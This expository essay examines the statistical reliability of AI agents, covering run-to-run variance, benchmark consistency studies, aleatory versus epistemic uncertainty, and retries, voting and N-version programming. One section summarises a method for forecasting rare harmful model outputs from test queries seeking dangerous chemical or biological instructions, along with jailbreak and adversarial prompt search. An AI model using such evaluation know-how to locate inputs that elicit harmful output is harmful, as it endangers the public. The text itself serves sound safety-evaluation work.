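With five attempts per task, the agent would get mixed results on about 37 percent of tasks. Devstral-2, a larger model, was steadier in the other harness, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent.

Each configuration's best and worst scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview scored between 31.6 and 37.0 percent. A developer who compares one run of an old agent with one run of a new one could easily report an improvement of two or three points that does not exist.

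All ten runs used the same tasks, so this spread comes only from the E[p(1 − p)] part of the variance. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. It would have been 2.1 points if every task had been equally hard, and zero if every result had repeated. The ratio of the squares, (1.5/2.1)², suggests that variation between runs makes up roughly half of the total variance, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. The other half comes from the choice of tasks. It adds a further uncertainty of about 1.5 points to any estimate of how the agent would do on other software problems, and more repeats on these 500 tasks would not reduce it.

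Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. The table gives the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
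| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so the increases are weak evidence that temperature zero widens the spread. But temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The largest gain from retrying also came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2's solve rate in R2E-Gym was 24.9 points higher with five attempts than with one.

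Rounding and server load, which cause much of the variation at temperature zero, directly affect only a few tokens, but a single changed token can change the outcome. In DeepSWE-preview's runs in nano-agent, two attempts typically first differed at the fifth token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th at zero. In one task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model searched only the file where it assumed the class to be, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

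Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point improvement with 80 percent probability takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to comparisons of agents on the same 500 tasks.

### Accuracy and consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate models also give more consistent results. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The temperature was set to zero wherever the model allowed it.

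The score for each task was (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average over tasks measures the same between-run variance as before, but a higher score means less variance. With only five runs, the score somewhat overstates consistency, because a task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

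All the models were only modestly consistent, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to disturbances and the accuracy of the agent's own confidence, rose slightly over 24 months, while task accuracy rose much more. The reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

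Rabanser and colleagues discuss two objections to treating reliability as a separate quantity. One is that sufficient capability makes it redundant. This is true as accuracy approaches 100 percent. An agent with 95 percent accuracy has a consistency of at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81, and one with perfect accuracy has a consistency of 1. But at lower accuracy, consistency can vary widely. An agent with 80 percent accuracy can have any consistency from 0.36, like Agent A, to 1, like Agent B.

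The other objection is that people do not always want the qualities being measured. A writer who asks for ideas twice would want different ones the second time, and an agent that fails a task every time is consistent but not useful. This is a good reason not to combine all the measures into one score, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may leave out the measures of how similar an agent's steps are. The objection is weaker when the measure is whether an agent handles a refund correctly each time.

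Their work with τ-bench also shows that a faulty test can make a good agent look faulty. They dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a good agent fails on every run, and the task looks like an input with q(x) = 1. Such tasks inflate τ² and make failures look more repeatable than they are.

Harder coding tasks show the same gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents answered questions about large programs, wrote tests and reorganised code. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5 percent of attempts but solved only 29.2 percent of the tasks all three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in more attempts than Gemini 3.1 Pro (31.6 against 25.2 percent), but the two solved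 nearly the same share of tasks all three times (14.4 and 13.9 percent). A language model did part of the grading, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grading rather than the agents.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency even in questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in families of four, each made up of close variants of one original. They used an original only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

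The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The weakest model in the main comparison scored 18.6 percent on this stricter measure.

Much of the drop in the best models' scores follows from the stricter rule. If each answer has a 97 percent chance of being right, four independent answers will all be correct only 89 percent of the time. The stricter score is still useful to someone who needs a whole series of simple steps to go right, but it does not imply that the models have a further defect that the single-try score missed.

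The five best models also succeeded at least once in every family, but this does not establish whether their failures come from the inputs or from the runs. A model that always misses one of a family's four variants and never misses the other three could get the same family score as a model that occasionally misses each of them. The types of error suggest that the inputs matter, since 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. The questions were also chosen because models had failed on them, so a 3 percent error rate here does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

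### When a difference between runs comes from the input

An agent's results can vary because the task is not fully specified. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36 percent every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42 percent of the tasks.

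Further tests changed one condition at a time. In one, three smaller models ran without the sampler's randomness and with batch-invariant arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. All three models still sometimes failed tasks they had solved before, so the sampler could not have been the only source of variation.

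In two other experiments, researchers changed what stronger agents saw. In one, they varied the desktop's appearance slightly between runs in ways that did not affect the task. In the other, they rewrote the instructions to state what would count as success.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3, altered desktop | pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
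| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most. When an agent reads an ambiguous request differently on different days, the ambiguity causes failures that look like bad luck, and a shop could remove it by having the agent ask the customer what she means. The experiment probably overstates what ordinary clarification would achieve, because the researchers took the missing details from the program that graded the tasks. Some of Claude's failures depended on screen details that a user would hardly notice. Whether such a detail counts as luck in the run or as a different input depends on how x is defined, as with the customer's wording in τ-bench.

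Sometimes a small change in the input affects the result far more than another run would. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial quality-control problems. At certain points, the agent has to check whether its data are fit for the next analysis. If a measuring gauge is too imprecise, for example, the agent should stop or take another route. The researchers prepared matching versions of the same step, one with good data and one with bad. On average, the agents acted correctly in 92 percent of the cases where they should have continued and in 19 percent of those where they should not have. In 174 of the errors, the agent calculated and reported the right warning sign but continued anyway.

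A company that tested only on good data would see a success rate of 92 percent, and repeating the test a hundred times would only confirm that figure. Telling the agents they could stop helped some more than others. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 17 to 44 percent on the cases where it should stop and did not fall on the others, but 12 of the 13 models stayed below 50 percent.

### Failures too rare for the test

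All of these failures are common enough to appear in a few hundred runs. Suppose instead that an agent discloses a customer's private data in five of every million requests. A test with 5,000 requests has a 97.5 percent chance of finding no disclosures, but a service that handles a billion requests will have about 5,000.

The same rate can come from very different distributions of q(x). Every request might carry a risk of five in a million, or one request in 100,000 might cause a disclosure half the time while the others never do. A test that runs each request once cannot distinguish these cases. If testers run each of their 5,000 requests 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one disclosure rises to 92 percent in the first case. In the second it is still only about 5 percent, because the test set probably contains none of the dangerous requests. Testers therefore need new requests, not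 just more repeats, to find failures concentrated in a few inputs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to get around the shortage of inputs by using near misses. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour, which is q(x) with that behaviour as the failure. This probability is usually tiny but is higher for some queries, and the method uses the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

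It works in four steps:

1. Estimate q for each of the test queries.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in a million, and convert the score back to a probability.

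The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the line implies

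−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−c),

with A and c taken from the fit. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a q of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the base-10 logarithm of q by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The method multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

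| One query in | reaches a q of at least | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 45% | forecast |

A hundred sampled answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. This method is fast and precise, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

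### How well the forecasts did

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

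For the probability of the single worst query, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. The forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

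They also forecast how often a query would exceed a chosen danger level, such as a 50 percent probability of producing a key word, when this happened too rarely in the test to measure. The method was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

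The risk to a whole service can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

An error of this size can be acceptable to a developer who only needs to know whether a failure is likely to appear at all. It is much larger than engineers would expect in a valve's failure rate, and it applies only to query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think that the line will extend that far, but they could not check, because no one can afford to run the billions of test queries needed.

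Small errors in the slope can then have very large effects. In the example above, where the slope is estimated from just ten test queries, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour at least half the time. If the one-in-100 query had a q of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the line would be flatter and the estimate would be about one in 400 trillion. The operator of a service with several billion queries would have to expect such a query under the first estimate but could practically ignore the possibility under the second.

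Two assumptions matter more than the choice of curve. The first is that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, which attackers can undermine by adapting to the model. The second is that the test reaches far enough into the tail for mild cases to predict severe ones. This holds for a refund agent that becomes gradually less reliable as messages grow stranger, but not for one with an isolated blind spot. If an agent fails only on messages dated 29 February, the ten worst queries from a test in June will not reveal the problem, and the line fitted to them will underestimate the risk.

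Developers can also search for bad inputs directly, by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves. This can find failures that random queries would miss. But as Jones and colleagues point out, it may turn up inputs so odd that no user would send them, and it can miss real dangers if developers search in the wrong place. Even a successful search doesn't measure how often inputs like the one it found will arrive.

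Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using customers' real queries. The highest q so far would show how close the model has come to a failure, and the developer would correct the forecast line using each week's queries. This reduces the problem of unrepresentative tests, but the developer has to estimate q for many queries, and the forecasts still would not predict a sudden change in what customers ask.

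## Whether training-run randomness is chance or ignorance

The shop can vary the inputs and the sampler's seed in its tests, but every test uses the same weights, so it never sees the other models that the same training recipe could have produced. If the training seed is a matter of chance, the shop can only allow for it, but if it is a matter of ignorance, the shop can test the agent to find out what kind of model it has.

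### One draw that every user shares

The argument for treating training-run randomness as ignorance is that training is over. The weights no longer change, every customer uses the same ones, and tests can show which model the run produced.

Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce a bad model that fails on 10 percent of demands, and the rest produce a good model that never fails. The recipe's failure probability per demand is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. An analyst who treats this as an independent 1 percent chance on each demand will get the average number of failures right but their distribution wrong. The table compares the two treatments for 1,000 demands on one deployed model.

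| | Fresh chance on each demand | One draw shared by all demands |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of no failures | 0.004% | 90% |
| Probability of 50 or more failures | practically 0 | 10% |
| Probability of a failure right after another failure | 1% | 10% |

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn against this mistake because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence. Here, all 1,000 demands depend on the same draw. A shop that sets aside money for ten wrong refunds will probably need none of it, but in one case out of ten it will need about ten times what it set aside.

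### What tests of the deployed model reveal

Bayes's theorem shows how much the shop learns from testing. If π is the share of training runs that yield a bad model and f is the bad model's failure probability, then after n failure-free tests

probability that the model is bad = π(1 − f)^n / (π(1 − f)^n + 1 − π).

A bad model passes 30 tests in a row with probability 0.9^30, or 4.2 percent, while a good one always passes. The probability that the deployed model is bad therefore falls from 10 percent to 0.0042/0.9042, or about 0.5 percent. The probability that the next demand fails falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. A single failure would have shown that the model was bad, because a good one never fails.

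Now suppose the bad model fails only once in 100,000 demands. It would pass 30,000 tests in a row 74 percent of the time, so passing them lowers the probability that a model is bad only from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent. The difference would still show up in a large service, where ten million demands would produce about 100 failures with the bad model and none with the good one.

After 300,000 tests without a failure, the probability would fall to about 0.6 percent, but at one test a minute this would take almost seven months, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's labels depend on whether the analyst sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, so a shop that can run only 30,000 tests could reasonably call the seed aleatory, while a provider that can run millions could call it epistemic. Calling it aleatory doesn't make the demands independent,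 however, because a bad model is bad for all of them.

### Before the weights exist

A developer who has to forecast the reliability of next month's model can't test it yet. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as variation among units similar to the one under study. For this developer, the units are the models her training recipe could produce. She can estimate how often a training run goes wrong, but she can't find out in advance whether the next one will.

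The same applies to a shop whose provider often retrains. Suppose the provider trains a new model every month, one run in ten goes wrong, and the runs are independent. The shop then has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one bad model in a year, and it can't learn anything about next month's model by testing this month's. Over many years, its overall failure rate will approach the recipe's 1 percent, though no single model has that rate. But the runs may not be independent. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, new safety training on the same pretrained model left almost the same weak points, so twelve monthly updates of one pretrained model could amount to little more than one independent run.

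A regulator writing a rule for many future models can also treat the seed as chance. Suppose the rule requires 30 failure-free tests and covers 1,000 models, each from its own training run. In the first example, about 100 of the models will be bad, and about four of those will pass. If bad models fail only once in 100,000 demands, about 74 of the 100 would pass a rule requiring 30,000 tests. The regulator can predict these numbers fairly well without knowing which models are bad, and each provider can still investigate its own model.

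Providers may have reasons not to investigate. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm and leaves part of the assessment to providers. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the later guidelines specify how to calculate it. A provider could use the failure frequency in its own data as the probability, report zero whenever it had seen no failures, and so benefit from testing less. In the first example, it could report zero after one successful test, although Bayes's theorem still gives a 9 percent probability that the model is bad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

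### The question determines the label

*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), considers a crack in a weld. The crack's growth depends on local conditions, such as the metal's copper content and the flaw's shape. An engineer can treat those conditions as chance if she is asking about a randomly chosen spot. If she is asking about a particular spot, she could in principle examine it, so her uncertainty is epistemic. Similarly, training-run randomness can be treated as chance for the next model a provider will train, but uncertainty about the deployed model is epistemic.

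A report by PNNL, a US government laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label doesn't matter unless it affects decisions. By that standard, the label matters in the first example, because a shop that sees the seed as pure chance might skip 30 cheap tests. It matters less in the second, where 30,000 tests would hardly change the shop's estimate.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, offer a way to state both kinds of uncertainty without choosing between them. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a person's degree of belief. In their coin example, a person gives a single number for the probability of heads on the next toss. For the share of heads in 10,000 future tosses, she has to give a probability distribution over the possible shares. The average of that distribution is her probability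 of heads on the next toss, but the distribution can't be recovered from its average.

For the deployed agent in the first example, the failure frequency is zero with 90 percent probability and one in ten with 10 percent probability, which averages to 1 percent. A recipe that always yields a model failing once in 100 demands has the same average, but the shop could learn nothing new about the failure rate by testing such a model.

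Kaplan and Garrick also argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. In Los Angeles, somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have seen no risk in reaching inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have. Likewise, a provider whose tests have shown that a model is bad is no longer uncertain about the draw, while a shop that has not seen the results should still put the probability of a bad model at 10 percent.

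Structural engineers use a similar two-part description. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure that fails if the load exceeds its strength. If the strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the failure probability is 0.27 percent. If the average load were really 25, it would be about 1 percent. An engineer who doesn't know the true average load therefore has an inner layer of chance, the varying load, and an outer layer of ignorance about its average, which new data can narrow. For the refund agent, the outer layer is which model training produced, and the inner layer is which demands arrive and what the sampler draws.

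### Where the 10 percent comes from

The shop needs to know how often training goes wrong before it can use Bayes's theorem, and tests of one deployed model provide very little evidence about that. Kaplan and Garrick faced the same problem when estimating how often a turbine shuts down unexpectedly at a particular power plant. They first used general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants to estimate how the frequency varies between plants. They then used that distribution as their prior and updated it with the plant's own record.

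Models from other seeds can take the place of the similar plants. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models and found two bad ones. If she at first considered every share of bad runs equally likely, she should now put the probability that the next run goes wrong at 3/22, or 14 percent. If the next model then passes 30 tests, the probability that it is bad falls to 0.7 percent.

Training more models would give a more precise estimate of the share but would not show which kind the shop has. The NRC lecture gives a similar warning about pooled data. In its industry-wide figures from 2015, emergency diesel generators failed on 214 of 75,452 demands, or 0.28 percent. That estimate is precise for the industry, but the generators at one plant may fail more or less often.

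Developers of the largest models rarely have 20 training runs to compare, and often have only one, so they have to assume what share of runs would be bad. The table shows how much that assumption matters.

| Assumed share of bad runs | Probability of a bad model after 30 tests, if it fails once in 10 demands | Probability of a bad model after 30,000 tests, if it fails once in 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
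| 1% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 43% |

The results in the last column are close to whatever the analyst assumed. An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions could instead report a range, here a failure rate of between zero and one in 100,000 demands. This is honest but of limited use. As Li and colleagues note, interval methods have no built-in way to incorporate new data.

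### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

Machine-learning researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by varying the seed. They train several networks with the same design and data but different seeds, called a deep ensemble, and average their predictions. If the networks disagree about an input, the training data probably don't determine the answer.

The usual score relies on entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. With two options, entropy is 0 if one of them is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely. The score is

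disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose ten networks each estimate the probability that a refund request is valid.

| Estimates from the ten networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 90%, five say 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All say 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All say 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

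In the first row, each network is fairly confident, but half give one answer and half give the other, so more training data on such requests might resolve the disagreement. In the second row, every network gives the two answers similar probabilities, possibly because the request lacks necessary information, such as the date of purchase.

Disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty about the right answer given the training data, and a developer hopes to reduce it with more training data. The shop, by contrast, doesn't know how often its own model fails, and it can learn that by testing the model. If the model is deterministic, running it once on a request shows what it does with that request, however much the other networks disagree.

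Confusion between these meanings is common. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) finds that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues reject the usual link between random weights and reducible uncertainty as spurious. They also warn that the disagreement score, which they call BALD and which researchers use to choose new training examples, can be a highly inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run.

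Jain and Bates investigated why deep ensembles work well in practice. In Bayesian theory, epistemic uncertainty is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Jain and Bates estimated this quantity with the bootstrap, which simulates collecting a new training set by randomly counting some existing examples more than others. For most tasks, they made ten such versions of the data and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. This let them split the estimate into a part due to the seed and a part due to the data.

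Across four classification tasks, the data part was only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. The ratio was lowest for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and highest for pictures of skin lesions, where there were only 900 training examples. An ordinary deep ensemble, which trains every network on the original data, gave scores 83 to 94 percent as large as the seed part and ranked the inputs in much the same order, so it captured most of the bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that a developer may reduce uncertainty more by adding networks to an ensemble than by collecting more data, but this doesn't help a developer who uses a single network.

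Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian quantity as the training set grows. However, the proof assumes that training always finds the weights that best fit the data and that the data determine a single solution. The seed would then make no difference, so the proof gives little direct support to the seed part, which is the larger part in practice. Jain and Bates acknowledge that some of their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

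### Errors that every seed makes

The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights would give exactly the right probabilities, which excludes errors from the network's design. It further assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the cases the network will be used on, so it does not cover errors from outdated or mislabelled examples.

Suppose the shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but all the training examples date from before the change. A customer asks for a refund on day 45. All ten networks assign a 99 percent probability to the request being valid, as in the last row of the table, so their disagreement is zero even though they are all wrong. Training a thousand more networks with different seeds would not reveal the error, and adding more examples from the same period would only make the networks more confident.

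Models trained in similar ways can also share weaknesses without anyone knowing the cause. Most of the prompts that reliably made one of Chang and colleagues' models fail also made another fail, even though it came from a separate pretraining run on the same data. A developer who looked only for disagreement between the two models would have missed these shared failures.

Shared errors also limit how much a developer can gain by choosing among seeds. The first example assumes that the seeds share no errors, because its good model never fails. If every model also failed on another 1 percent of demands because of the outdated policy, the recipe's failure probability would be about 2 percent, and discarding the bad models would remove only half of that.

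Testing the deployed model can catch both kinds of error if the tester knows the right answers from another source. For example, checking the response to a single refund request on day 45 against the current policy would expose the fault in any of the ten networks.

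## When failures coincide: retries, voting and many copies

If one attempt fails 1 percent of the time, two independent attempts both fail once in 10,000 times. A shop might hope to make its refund agent far more reliable by letting it try again, running several copies and taking a vote, or asking a second model. All three methods rely on one attempt succeeding where another fails. How often that happens depends on whether the attempts differ only in the sampler's draws, or also in the training seed or how the system was built.

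### Retrying a failed request

When the same model retries a request, only the sampler's draws change. Both attempts at input x fail with probability q(x)², so the shop's failure rate after one retry is the average of q(x)² over all requests. A retry cuts the invented sound model's failure rate from 32 in 10,000 requests to fewer than one. The rate for the model with the blind spot falls only from 127 to 100, because 100 of the 10,000 requests are gift returns, which it always fails.

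These figures assume that the shop notices every failure. Suppose instead a check catches 90 percent of wrong decisions and never rejects a right one. If 1.8 percent of requests fail, the check misses the failure in 0.18 percent of requests. In another 0.03 percent, it catches the first failure but the retry fails too, for a total of 0.21 percent. Further retries can't bring the rate below 0.18 percent, so the shop would gain more from a better check than from more retries.

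A retry can do more if something else also changes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes fault-tolerant Tandem systems that ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled computers. The copies were rarely in exactly the same state, and the systems tolerated 82 percent of software failures. In another experiment, researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time. Rewording a customer's message might likewise fix a failure caused by an odd phrase, but it won't help if the model mishandles every gift return.

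### Votes among copies

A vote needs no separate check. The shop can run the agent three times and take the decision that at least two runs agree on. If the only options are to approve or refuse, and each run is wrong with probability q, the vote is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

If each run independently gets a request wrong with probability q, the chance that most of three runs are wrong is 2.8 percent for q = 0.1 and 65 percent for q = 0.6. With 21 runs, the figure for q = 0.6 rises to 83 percent. Voting favours the model's more common answer, so it reduces failures on requests the model usually gets right and increases them on requests it usually gets wrong. Where q = 1, voting makes no difference.

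Copies of a model at different shops also share its weaknesses. A thousand shops that use one model make their random draws separately but share one set of weights. If a holiday brings all of them an unfamiliar kind of request, the copies may all start failing in the same week. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about ordinary programs, where copying a component also copies its design faults.

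### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers tried to avoid shared faults with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and a vote decides between their outputs. They hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes, so their programs would fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal for this method to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made code cheap to produce.

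Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow, even if the teams never communicate. They define θ(x) as the probability that an independently developed program fails on input x. The argument has three steps:

1. On a given input x, two such programs both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The next input is random, so the overall probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over the operational profile, written E[θ²].
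3. The variance of θ is the average of its squares minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ.

Therefore

probability that both fail = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.5 for 2 percent of inputs and 0 for the rest. Each program then fails 1 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.5). Both fail 0.5 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.5²), fifty times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the input must be among the 2 percent, so the chance that the other fails too is 50 percent instead of 1 percent.

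In this example, using two programs still halves the failure rate if only one of them has to be right, as when either program can shut down a reactor. A majority vote among any odd number of programs leaves the failure rate at 1 percent, because the majority is still wrong half the time on the hard inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case that they thought reasonable to expect in practice. No input made more than a tenth of the programs fail, and each program failed on average twice in 10,000 demands. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it more than 100,000-fold. Reaching one failure in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

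These results are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that teams might write. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but someone has to test them to find out.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

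Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

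In the published counts, a program failed an average of 702 times in the million tests, and a pair of programs failed together an average of 13 times. If one right answer is enough, adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together about 0.36 times on average, a reduction by a factor of nearly 2,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

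Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were also short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it.

### Deliberately different methods

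The 1985 formula assumes that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

probability that both fail = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

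Suppose each of two methods produces programs that fail half the time on 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest. Take one program from each method. If the methods have the same hard inputs, the two programs fail together 0.5 percent of the time. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together 0.25 percent of the time, and if they share none, the programs never fail together.

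Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation from two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in the second experiment, which was rather contrived because its researchers had planted errors in the programs. A different method can also be a bad choice if its programs are much less reliable. When three programs vote by majority, mixing methods can even do worse than using one method for all three.

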